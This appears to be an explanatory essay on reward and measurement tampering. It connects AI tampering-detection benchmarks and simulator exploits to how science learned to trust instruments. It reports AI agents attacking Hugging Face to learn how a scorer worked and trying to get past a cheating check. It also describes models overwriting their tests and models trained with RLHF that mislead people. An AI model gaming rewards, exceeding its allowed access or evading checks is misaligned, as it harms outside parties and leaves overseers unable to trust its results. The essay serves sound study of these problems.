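*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault scenario into an experiment. Each example in its four datasets consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. In the trusted part of the data, which represents situations people understand well, the measurements always agree with the truth. In the rest, the measurements are sometimes all yes when the true answer is no.

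A detector is allowed to learn from the texts and the measurements, but not from the true answers. The researchers then show it real and fake successes, and measure how often it scores a randomly chosen real one above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Dataset | True question | Measurements | How the detectors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is a "diamond" still in a list after a short program has run? | Three properties of the list that the program prints | Four beat the simple baselines |
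| Generated stories | Does the AI in a story really reach its profit target? | GPT-4's predictions of what three audits would find | The best beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a condition that triggers three edits? | Whether the edited text has the three expected features | Two beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | Does a program do what its description asks? | The results of 5 to 10 tests | The simple baselines did better |

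The detector that did best on the stories and the text properties relies on disagreement between measurements. If some are positive and others negative, something like tampering has probably happened and only partly worked. Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the measurements, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to separate examples with conflicting measurements from those with consistent, trusted ones. They hoped that complete tampering would look similar to partial tampering inside the model, so that the classifier would also flag cases in which tampering had made every measurement wrong.

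This worked to some extent, but on the stories, no detector came close to a classifier trained on the true answers, which was nearly perfect. The paper is inconsistent about the vault. According to its main text, the detectors fell well short of such a classifier, but according to its summary table, four came close.

The programs are the most realistic of the four datasets. One example is a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first, so it passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The detectors look for tampering in the underlying model's own knowledge, which works only if the model has that knowledge. Here they had little knowledge to draw on, because the model was poor at predicting both the test results and the true answers.

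These results are from 2023, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters. No model in the study had learned to tamper. The researchers constructed the false successes by writing templates or prompting GPT-4, so the study doesn't show whether a detector would catch tampering that a model had discovered during training. Discouragingly, a similar detector that Wen and colleagues tried a year later barely worked on models that had learned through RLHF to mislead people. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, EleutherAI's page about its own project, describes the most common approach in practice as some version of asking the model what it thinks.

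### What does a tampering learner still know?

A learner that tampers with its reward doesn't necessarily lose touch with the world. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent observes its reward as one part of its input, so it can overwrite that part and leave the rest intact. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them. In a further version, the world can alter the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue, for a simplified case, that the reward-seeking agent then behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It already gets the maximum reward and can lose it only if a change to its code stops it from collecting the reward, so it needs accurate information to prevent such a change.

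Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent has less reason to tamper with a camera it shares with the reward program, because a fake picture would also deprive the agent of information it may need. If each has its own camera, the agent can feed the reward program a fake picture and still see clearly.

On this view, tampering separates what the learner is rewarded for from what it knows. This is possible because these theoretical agents learn about the world from all their observations and use the reward to choose between actions. A language model trained with RLVR has no such separate learning process, since only the reward determines which of its answers training reinforces. A model that overwrites its tests, as Wu and Tang's Phi-4-mini did, therefore also loses the feedback that would have taught it to program.

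When an agent is rewarded for tampering with its instruments, training corrects some of its mistaken beliefs about them. If it is wrong about where a camera points or which file holds the tests, its attempt to tamper fails and earns nothing. The robot hand shows that simple tampering can work without accurate beliefs, because a lucky habit is enough if the instrument never changes. Tampering with an unfamiliar or well-protected instrument takes a more accurate picture of how it works, so rewarding tampering can teach a learner more about its instruments but nothing about what they measure.

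An incident in July 2026 suggests that some current AI systems will attack an outside company to find out how an instrument works. OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks when about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' records with OpenAI's cooperation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by a wish to steal answers. Many of the agents could not pass honestly because faults in the benchmark made their tasks impossible. METR had to rely on AI systems that it calls often unreliable to read much of the record, so its account of the agents' motives is uncertain in places.

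The agents were also wrong about the scorer. They had concluded from the paper describing the benchmark that the scorer would examine the record of their work for signs of cheating, and much of their joint effort before the attack went into getting past that check. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented it.

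## What happens when a skill learned in a simulator meets the physical world?

Some skills a robot learns in a simulator work well in the physical world, but others fail at once because they depended on a mistake in the simulator. A simulator is a program that calculates, in small time steps, how a robot and the objects around it would move. Engineers rely on simulators because trial and error on real machines is slow and breaks things. Learning this way can take billions of calls to a simulator, according to *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023).

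During this training, the simulator, rather than the physical world, determines what each action leads to, and the reward depends on the result. If the policy can learn to trigger an error in the simulated physics, it can exploit that error as it would a fault in a checker. It doesn't have to tamper with any sensor, since the sensors report the simulated scene correctly.

### Why simulators get the physics wrong

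A simulator moves time forward in steps of length Δt. The simplest rule, Euler's method, treats a body's velocity v and acceleration a as constant during each step:

x_new = x + vΔt and v_new = v + aΔt,

where x is the position. For a weight on a spring, a = −ω²x, where ω is larger the faster the weight swings back and forth, and the energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Substituting the two updates shows that each step multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²Δt². A real spring never gains energy by itself. But if ωΔt is 0.1, the simulated one gains 1 per cent per step and has 2.7 times its original energy after 100 steps. Doubling ω quadruples the gain per step. Most current robot simulators calculate the new velocity first and then move the body at that velocity, which largely prevents this steady growth.

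Contact is harder to simulate. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* that real contact forces come from atoms repelling each other and from microscopic bumps that catch and deform. Nobody can calculate these processes for a whole robot, so simulators reproduce only their overall effects, keeping surfaces from passing through each other and making sliding use up energy.

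Simulators get even these effects slightly wrong. They check for collisions only at each time step, so a moving foot can already be inside the floor when the simulator detects the contact. The simulator then has to push the foot out, and moving it 1 centimetre in a single 2-millisecond step takes a speed of 5 metres per second, which no real floor would give the foot.

Friction has similar problems. The usual law limits the friction force to μ times the force pressing the surfaces together, whatever the direction of sliding. Some simulators replace this circular limit with a square one because it is easier to calculate, which allows about 41 per cent too much friction along the square's diagonals. Others use an approximation in which sliding objects push on each other before they touch, at a distance of Δt × μ × the sliding speed. With a time step Δt of 2 milliseconds, a μ of 0.5 and a speed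 of 1 metre per second, that distance is 1 millimetre. Le Lidec and colleagues call it an open question whether this matters for robots. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) attributes such approximations to the need for speed.

Most of these errors are too small to matter in ordinary motion, but training favours any motion that turns them into reward. There are many documented cases of reinforcement learning exploiting such errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) claims that it will "inevitably" find and exploit the smallest inaccuracies, which seems too strong, since models in the experiments with planted triggers left some faults unused.

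### Creatures that exploited their physics

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms score many candidate designs, copy the best with random changes, and repeat. Like training a policy by gradient descent, this process favours whatever scores highly.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. His simulator used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary movement. Some of the swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which built up errors in the calculation and propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The spring calculation suggests that fast twitching worked because the false energy grows with the square of the frequency. Creatures that Sims selected for jumping exploited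 an error in the collision code, which threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. After repairs to the simulator, the creatures evolved movements that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, and the time steps became so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. To prevent this, the team increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum creature size and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

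Robert Feldt used evolution to design a braking system for aircraft landing on a carrier. The process produced almost perfect scores suspiciously soon. The winning designs applied a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

Correcting one error in a simulator isn't always enough. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next search produced a result that violated another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

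Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't tell us how often such exploits occur.

### Hide-and-seek

Reinforcement learning has produced similar behaviour. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams. The hiders earned +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The hiders learned to build forts from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place far from the fort.

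After 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the fort. They could do this because of a rule the designers had written, not because of a numerical error. The rule let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were on the ground, so an agent that held the box beneath it could move both. A person standing on a crate can't travel this way.

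Other tricks did exploit the simulated physics. According to Packt Hub, a technology news site, OpenAI published examples in which hiders abused contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Baker and colleagues confirm that agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics, but don't report how often.

The hiders responded to surfing by locking every box before they built their fort, which made surfing less useful but left the impossible physics in place. For agents that never leave the simulator, box surfing isn't a mistake, because a policy that relies on it correctly predicts the only world it has been in.

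### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a skill learned in a simulator is used in the physical world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, measure it for a policy π as

G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

where J is the average total reward, with later rewards counting for less. They separate this from the differences between the two environments themselves, and those go well beyond contact. A real battery's voltage drops under load, which weakens the motors. Real motors respond late, joints wear and cameras distort. Controllers often contain filters that the manufacturer doesn't disclose.

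A policy can still transfer if it tolerates these differences. Aljalbout and colleagues cite successes including robots that walk over difficult ground and drones that beat human champions in races. But *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) reports that walking policies often fail on real machines, and that traffic-light policies trained in simulators can hardly cope with real traffic.

### Measuring, randomising and retraining

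Engineers usually build a simulator, make it resemble the real system, and train the policy to tolerate the remaining differences. Then they repeatedly test the policy on the real robot, adjust the simulator, and retrain.

Suppose a robot has to push a box across a table. To measure the real system, engineers can record what happens during a series of pushes and replay the same actions in the simulator. The error is

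E = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖²,

the average squared distance between the simulated and real states over T time steps. If the simulated box slides further than the real one, the simulator probably has too little friction. Engineers adjust the friction, weights and delays until E is small.

Sometimes no simulator setting matches reality, for example because the simulator treats a soft object as rigid. Engineers can then train a neural network to predict the remaining difference between the two and use it to correct the simulator. Teams have done this for the air forces on fast drones and for a soft robot arm. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) warns that measurements fitted to one simulator may not carry over to another, which ties a team to its first choice. It also warns that a more faithful simulation can make it harder for a policy to learn.

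A simulator learned from recordings can fit them well and still be a poor place to train a policy, because the policy may leave the conditions the recordings cover. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined neural-network simulators trained on recorded motion of a four-legged robot. The simulators predicted held-out recordings accurately, but policies trained in them were useless. The 10,000 rows of data contained no falls for the networks to learn from. At most one of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall, yet the same policies fell in all 80 episodes outside the learned simulators. The failed policies had moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of a policy the original developers had trained.

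These simulators were trained to predict a fixed record of data, the kind of training that best fits Yudkowsky's account of beliefs. They predicted well where the record had data, but the policies reached situations it didn't cover. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proposes training the simulator against a policy chosen to maximize the difference between its simulated and real rewards. Engineers would still need real data to measure the real rewards.

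The second remedy, domain randomisation, varies the simulator's settings during training. The policy then has to maximise its average reward over all of them:

maximise E_ξ[J_ξ(π)],

where ξ stands for one random choice of friction, weight, delay and so on. A push that works only at one exact level of friction fails in most of these simulations, so training favours a policy that watches the box and adjusts. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) found that policies with a memory coped better with this variety and adapted to large errors in calibration.

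*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that engineers who randomise a simulator's settings usually calibrate it first with measurements of the real system, so that the random range includes that system. In *Active Domain Randomization* (2019), Mehta, Diaz and colleagues found that sampling every setting equally often can produce worse and less consistent policies. They got better results by training more on the most informative settings.

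Varying a simulator's settings removes an exploit only if the exploit depends on something that varies. In hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues randomised the number of agents, the boxes, the walls and the starting positions. Agents still learned to box surf, because the rule that allowed it was the same in every game. With much less variety, the agents went through fewer stages of strategy and never learned to box surf.

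The third remedy is to train the policy further on data from the real robot, or to mix real and simulated data from the start. One method that Aljalbout and colleagues describe uses a small amount of real data to penalise learning from simulated events that differ greatly from reality. Training on the real robot also needs a reward that the robot can measure. A simulator can base the reward on exact collisions, for example, but a real robot may be unable to detect them. Engineers then have to rely on sensors, despite their weaknesses as checkers.

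### Do simulated and real success rates agree?

*SimFoundry* (2026) compares how often robot-control models succeed on a real robot and in simulated versions of the same tasks. The table shows the three models with results on all three tasks, listing the real success rate before the simulated one.

| Task | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | 100% / 34% | 100% / 64% | 40% / 0% |
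| Store a marker | 48% / 4% | 60% / 20% | 32% / 0% |
| Throw away trash | 20% / 0% | 48% / 4% | 0% / 0% |

The simulator was used only to test the models here, so the figures don't show what a policy loses by learning in it. They do show that a simulator can be far too harsh. GR00T N1.6 stacked real dishes in 40 per cent of its attempts but never succeeded in simulation. Because every simulated attempt failed, a reward from this simulator would have given the model no information about which attempts could succeed on real dishes.

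The simulator was better at ranking the models. The correlation between real and simulated success ranged from 0.88 to 0.92 across tasks, though each correlation was calculated from only three models.

Some failures in simulation come entirely from the simulator. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, tested more than ten models on five robot benchmarks. Often a model put the object in the right place, but the simulator then ejected it at several metres per second while removing a false overlap. The benchmarks' scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. Zhou and colleagues built a tool that flags any object that starts moving on contact faster than gravity or the robot could make it move. In the repaired simulator, the ranking of five models followed their ranking on a real robot.

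### Who receives the correction?

A simulator exploit fails the first time a robot tries it in the physical world. A real swimming robot would gain no energy from rapid twitching, because that gain comes from errors in the simulator's Euler integration. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that reality hits back at wrong predictions. But the failed policy usually doesn't change as a result, so it would make the same mistake on the next attempt.

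When a policy trained in a simulator fails on a robot, the engineer can learn from the failure only if the cause can be found. A robot may fall because of unexpected friction, a weak battery or a delayed signal, and Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a success rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. Correcting the simulator benefits every policy trained in it afterwards, but the original policy benefits only if it is retrained, either in the corrected simulator or on data from the robot's own sensors.

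Training directly on hardware avoids the simulator's errors, but the learner can still depend on incidental conditions of the test. Lehman and colleagues describe how Adrian Thompson used evolution to configure a real chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did so perfectly. But all the tests took place in one laboratory, and the circuit worked only at that laboratory's temperature and relied on peculiarities of that particular chip.

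Engineers can also miss rare failures. If a robot fails once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 95 per cent chance that 50 test runs will show no failure. A simulator trained on recordings of those failure-free runs could have the same gap as the four-legged robot's simulator.

Other failures appear only after testing ends. Parts wear out and batteries age, and simulators rarely include either. A gripper may pass every test in its first week, then start dropping things months later because its pads have worn smooth. The policy will keep using the same grip unless somebody records the failures and uses them for training.

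## How does science come to trust instruments that can err?

When a measurement surprises scientists, they have to find out whether the theory or the instrument is wrong, just as an engineer whose robot falls has to find out whether the policy, the simulator or the battery was at fault. Scientists come to trust an instrument mainly by testing it on cases where they already know the answer and by checking that it gives consistent results. These methods have a good record, although they can miss a fault for years. Developers can use the same methods on checkers but get less protection from them, because training steers a policy towards the errors that a checker rewards, whereas a neutrino does not adapt to errors in the clock that times it.

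### Does a failed prediction count against the theory?

Suppose a chemist believes that a bottle contains pure alcohol, which boils at about 78°C at normal air pressure. She heats the liquid, and the thermometer reads 82°C when it boils. She can't tell from the reading alone whether the alcohol contains water, the thermometer is faulty, or the air pressure is unusually high.

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, made this point about physics in general in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* explains that a hypothesis h predicts a result e only together with background assumptions b. If e doesn't happen, then h or b is false, but logic can't determine which. Philosophers call this view holism because an experiment tests the theory and the assumptions about the instrument as a whole.

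The chemist can still test her assumptions separately. She can put the thermometer in boiling water and check the air pressure with a barometer. Those tests rest on assumptions too, but different ones. In *Observation*, Kosso (1998) argues that an observation can break the circle if the theories behind it are independent of the theory it is testing.

Prior beliefs also affect what people see. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson called seeing a "theory-laden" undertaking in 1958. The same encyclopedia's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of Arthur Worthington, who studied the splashes of falling drops in 1875. He lit each splash with a flash and drew what he had seen, a neat, symmetrical pattern. When he began photographing splashes in 1894, they turned out to be irregular. He then found that he had also drawn some irregular splashes in the earlier years but had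 dismissed them as accidents.

People with opposing theories can agree on a measurement. Joseph Priestley thought burning released a substance called phlogiston, and Antoine Lavoisier thought it used up oxygen. Both mixed gases over water and recorded how far the water level moved. Priestley took the change to show how much phlogiston a gas contained and Lavoisier took it to show how much oxygen, but they reported the same levels.

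### The first thermometers

The chemist can test her thermometer in boiling water because somebody has already worked out a temperature scale. The people who built the first thermometers had to do without one. They marked the height of the liquid in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divided the space between into equal parts. For a column of height L, the reading is

T = 100 × (L − L₀) / (L₁₀₀ − L₀),

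where L₀ and L₁₀₀ are the heights at the two marks. The formula assumes that the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. As *Tale of the Thermometer* (2020) points out, nobody can verify that assumption without measuring the expansion at known temperatures, which requires a thermometer.

The assumption can't be true of every liquid. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang compares three kinds of thermometer in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and lecture notes from NYU reproduce his figures:

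| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers agree at 0 and 100 only because their makers marked them to agree there. To infer temperature from the height of a liquid, you need the law that connects them, but to discover that law you already need to know the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, meaning measurement that relies on a law of nature.

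Jean-André De Luc tried to solve this by mixing hot and cold water. Equal weights of water at 0 and 100 degrees should mix to 50 degrees if water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. De Luc concluded that mercury was the best liquid for thermometers. But John Dalton argued that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had assumed, and René Just Haüy argued that they were cooler. They could not settle the question without a thermometer they all trusted.

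In the 1840s the French scientist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. If a type of thermometer measures temperature correctly, any two thermometers of that type must agree when they are in the same place. Regnault could therefore put two of them in the same hot bath and reject the type if they disagreed.

According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Air thermometers, which rely on the pressure of air in a sealed container, agreed to within about 0.3°C even when the air inside them had different densities. One reason is that glass also expands when heated, which affects air thermometers less because air responds much more strongly to heat than mercury does.

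Regnault had eliminated a rival without proving that the air thermometer was right. Every thermometer of one type could be wrong in the same way, and he never showed that air expands evenly with temperature. His comparisons also stopped at about 340°C. The potter Josiah Wedgwood worked with much hotter furnaces and measured their heat by how much clay shrank. Chang concludes that the standards used by Wedgwood's critics were as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

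The same kind of test works on checkers. If one test suite passes a program and another suite for the same problem fails it, at least one suite is wrong, and we can tell that without knowing whether the program is correct. Finding out which one is wrong takes more work, as it did when Zhang compared the original and extended tests.

### The experimenter's regress

A thermometer measures something everybody agrees exists, but physicists who build an instrument to look for something new can't be sure what it should show. To know whether a result is correct, they need to know whether the instrument is good, but they judge the instrument by whether its results are correct. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress in *Changing Order* (1985).

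Collins's main example was Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that Einstein's theory predicts. Weber looked for them with large metal bars, which a passing wave should set ringing. Six other experiments failed to find the waves. Collins argued that no formal rule could show whether Weber's critics had disproved his result or built worse detectors.

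Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) that scientists have good, though fallible, ways out of the circle. One is to calibrate an instrument by testing it on something whose effect they already know. If a new spectrometer (an instrument that separates light into its colours) correctly shows the known lines of hydrogen, people have reason to believe what it shows for an unknown substance.

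Weber's critics calibrated their detectors. In *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector*, Levine and Garwin (1975) describe applying small electrical forces of known strength to a 480-kilogram aluminium bar at 100 random moments. Their normal analysis, which had no information about the timing, found 98 of the 100. In 27 days of recording, they found at most one pulse that stood out from the background noise. They also had a reason from astronomy to doubt Weber. If the waves came from our galaxy, his few detections a day would mean that it was converting much of its mass into waves within 100 million years, but other evidence put its age at around 10 billion years.

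Weber's method of analysis could not detect such calibration pulses. Franklin adds that Weber admitted a programming error had produced false matches between his two detectors. He also notes that Weber had reported matches between recordings made four hours apart. Franklin concludes that physicists rejected Weber's result for good reasons, even though they followed no fixed rule.

Collins answers that calibration need not have settled the matter, because Weber could have denied that an electrical force affects a bar in the same way as a gravitational wave. He also says that he never accused Weber's critics of being irrational. Calibration does depend on the known signal resembling the unknown one, but this is a weak defence of Weber, who made other errors and whose critics detected their own calibration signals. Franklin also considers the case atypical, since physicists can usually establish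 that a calibration signal is adequate.

Collins himself describes an easier case, in which a researcher had great trouble copying a new type of laser, but everybody could tell when it finally worked because it could vaporise concrete. It is similarly easy to check whether a program sorts a list correctly, but often harder to tell whether an essay or a piece of advice is good.

### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

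Calibration can also fail because an instrument changes after the test. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled faster than light. The neutrinos went about 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. *Some light on "Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector"* (2011), an early response, puts their speed at 7.4 kilometres per second above that of light. They would therefore arrive about 60 nanoseconds early on a journey that takes light 2.4 milliseconds.

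Physicists had strong reasons to doubt OPERA's faster-than-light result. Neutrinos from a supernova that astronomers observed in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, while OPERA's neutrinos appeared to exceed it by about 25 parts in a million. The supernova neutrinos had much less energy, however, so they did not strictly rule out OPERA's result.

The team had checked its equipment carefully. It had measured the distance to within 20 centimetres, which light covers in less than a nanosecond, and Swiss and German metrology institutes had tested the satellite link between the clocks at the two sites. The team had also measured how long a time signal took to travel down an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre to the detector, and two methods, one used in 2006 and the other in 2007, gave the same answer. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in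 the CNGS* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes these checks, and its corrected version explains what went wrong.

In December 2011 the team measured the fibre again and found that its delay was 73.2 nanoseconds longer than before. An optical cable was not properly connected, so less light reached the device that turned the signal into an electrical pulse. The pulse rose more slowly and triggered the detector's clock later. The clock therefore ran late and recorded neutrinos as arriving earlier than they did.

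The clock had a second fault that worked in the other direction. It gained 124 nanoseconds per second, and the system reset it every 0.6 seconds. Its lead therefore grew from almost nothing just after a reset to about 74 nanoseconds just before the next one, which was enough to cancel the cable's error almost completely.

With both faults corrected, the neutrinos' measured arrival was 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light's would have been. The statistical uncertainty was 7.4 nanoseconds and the equipment added an uncertainty of about 8, so the result is consistent with the speed of light. It also agrees with the result of Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), who timed neutrinos from the same beam with a separate detector in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS*.

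Repeating the measurement with the same clock had not exposed the fault. In late 2011 CERN sent neutrinos in very short bursts so that the team could time them individually. This test ruled out errors in the statistical method, but the signal still passed through the bad connection. Recording four times as many neutrinos would have halved the statistical uncertainty but left the 73-nanosecond error unchanged.

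Records from a neighbouring detector, LVD, showed when the problem began. Some cosmic-ray particles crossed both detectors, which stand about 160 metres apart. The time difference between the two recordings jumped in about August 2008, after the last fibre check, and returned to normal when the team reconnected the cable.

For more than three years, the instrument's readings conflicted with a belief that was probably true. A model trained to predict OPERA's recorded times would have lowered its predictive loss by learning that neutrinos arrive 60 nanoseconds early. The physicists could reject that conclusion because they had evidence besides the recordings and could inspect the cable.

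### Instruments and rewards

A failed unit test raises Duhem's problem, since the program, the test or the machine may be at fault. The OPERA team spent more than two months investigating one such question. A training run raises a huge number of them, and its updates can change only the policy, even when the checker is at fault. Chang and colleagues at Amazon avoided some of these mistaken updates by discarding attempts in which the sandbox had failed, but only when their software recognised the failure.

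Developers can calibrate a checker much as Levine and Garwin calibrated their bar, by giving it known right and wrong answers and counting its mistakes. Researchers found this way that some judging models approve a lone punctuation mark. Collins's objection is stronger here than it was against Weber's critics, because the wrong answers a developer plants may not resemble those that training will produce. Wen and colleagues' detector of misleading models had a similar weakness.

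The larger difference is that training searches for whatever the checker accepts. Suppose a thermometer's readings scatter randomly around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The average of 100 readings will usually be within 0.02 degrees of the truth. Someone who keeps only the highest of those readings will overestimate the temperature by about 0.25 degrees on average, even though the thermometer is the same.

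Training resembles keeping the highest reading, because it reinforces the answers that score best. A policy can learn to repeat exploitable errors, though not purely random ones, so a false-positive rate that developers measured before training may be far too low by the end. The bad connection did not affect how OPERA's neutrinos behaved, so the team could correct three years of recordings afterwards. A developer who finds a fault after training can correct the recorded rewards, but the policy has already learned from the faulty ones and needs more training.

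### Scientists who want a result

The closest parallel in science is a researcher who hopes for a particular result. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's laboratory reported that silicon and certain other elements gave off particles under radioactive bombardment. His assistants watched a screen for faint flashes. James Chadwick, from Ernest Rutherford's rival laboratory, visited and secretly alternated normal runs with runs in which no particles could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate either way, and both laboratories rejected the data.

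Scientists can also select results after measuring them. In 1912 Robert Millikan, who was measuring the charge of the electron, wrote "Publish" beside the data from one oil drop. After he calculated a charge that didn't fit his other results, he wrote "Won't work", and he never published the data or explained why he had left them out. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas stopped looking for errors in a measurement of the electron's magnetism once it matched their theory. Later experiments converged on a different value. AI developers may be prone to the same mistake, since they hope to see reward rise.

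Particle physicists learned to require stronger evidence when they search in more places. In the 1960s they looked for new particles as bumps in graphs, and usually accepted a bump three standard deviations above the background. Chance produces one that large at any given position on a graph 0.27 per cent of the time, so 1,000 positions would yield two or three false discoveries. After somebody pointed out how many graphs physicists drew each year, they raised the standard to four standard deviations, which cuts the expected number to 0.06. A higher threshold reduces chance errors, but it doesn't help when a checker gives full marks to a wrong answer.

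Chadwick's method is more useful for AI training, because the assistants could not adjust their reports to a condition they didn't know about. A held-out test works similarly, since the policy receives no reward from it. But a test loses some of this protection when developers use it to choose between versions of a model, as the Amazon team did, because picking the highest scorer slightly optimizes the model for the test.

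## Could a false model of the world pass every independent measurement?

A false model of the world is very unlikely to pass many independent measurements by luck. It can still pass every test people run if the tests share a fault, or if none of them covers the part of the world the model gets wrong. Measurements are independent when their errors have different causes, so one fault can't corrupt them all. OPERA's repeat timing was not independent, because it went through the same bad connection as the original.

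### Thirteen ways to count molecules

By the start of the twentieth century, scientists had argued for nearly a hundred years about whether atoms and molecules exist. The French physicist Jean Perrin did more than anyone to end the dispute. Between 1908 and 1913 he brought together thirteen ways of finding Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole (a standard amount of a substance, 18 grams for water).

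Three of the methods were his own and used Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. If collisions with molecules cause the jiggling, the particles should thin out with height, as air does up a mountain. The number of particles n at height h should be

n = n₀ e^(−Nwh/RT),

where n₀ is the number at the bottom, w is a particle's weight in the liquid, R is a known constant for gases, T is the temperature and N is Avogadro's number. Perrin could measure everything except N, so he could solve for it. If N were ten times larger, the particles would thin out ten times as fast.

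Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, gives the early results, shown here in units of 10²³:

| Method | Avogadro's number |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | about 7 |
| Charge of the electron (Cavendish Laboratory) | 4.3 to 9.6 |
| Radiation from hot bodies (Planck) | 6.1 |
| Radiation from hot bodies (Lorentz) | 7.7 |
| Radioactivity (Rutherford) | 6.2 to 7.7 |
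| Height of particles in a liquid (Perrin) | 7.05 |
| Distance that particles wander (Perrin) | 7.05 |

Most of these methods relied on different phenomena and different assumptions. A mistake in the theory of gas viscosity, for example, would not affect a measurement of radioactivity. Coko adds that most of the researchers worked at the same time without knowing each other's results, so they could not have adjusted their figures to match. Perrin pointed out that his height experiment could have given any value from zero to infinity. If molecules did not exist, it would be a remarkable coincidence for gases, hot bodies and radioactive substances to all give roughly the same number.

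The agreement also supported the assumptions behind each method, such as the assumption that particles in a liquid behave like the molecules of a gas. This gave Perrin an answer to Duhem's point that no experiment tests a theory in isolation.

At first, some results disagreed. Einstein had published a formula for how far a particle should wander in a given time, and three researchers failed to confirm it. One of them, Victor Henri, filmed the particles and concluded that the formula did not apply to them. Perrin also suspected a mistake in the formula, but when he tested it on particles whose size he had already measured, he got 7.05 again.

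The modern value is 6.02, so both of Perrin's matching results were about 17 per cent too high, while Planck's was nearly right. Einstein noticed the difference from Planck's figure and suspected that Perrin had misjudged the size of his particles, which both of Perrin's calculations used. If he had measured the radius 5 per cent too small, the height method would have given a result 17 per cent too high and the wandering method one 5 per cent too high. That error would not explain why the two results matched so closely, but because they shared a measurement, they were not fully independent. Their agreement with Planck's rougher figure was better evidence for molecules than their agreement with each other.

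Philosophers still disagree about what the agreement proved. According to Coko, Robert Hudson thinks Perrin trusted his height method and used it to check the others. Coko reports that Bas van Fraassen, by contrast, thinks Perrin measured an important quantity in the theory without establishing that molecules exist. Coko replies that Perrin relied on agreement between independent methods from his first experiments onward, when he compared his own result with the one from gases. On this reading, no single method could have settled the matter, because each depended on too many untested assumptions.

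### How much is agreement worth?

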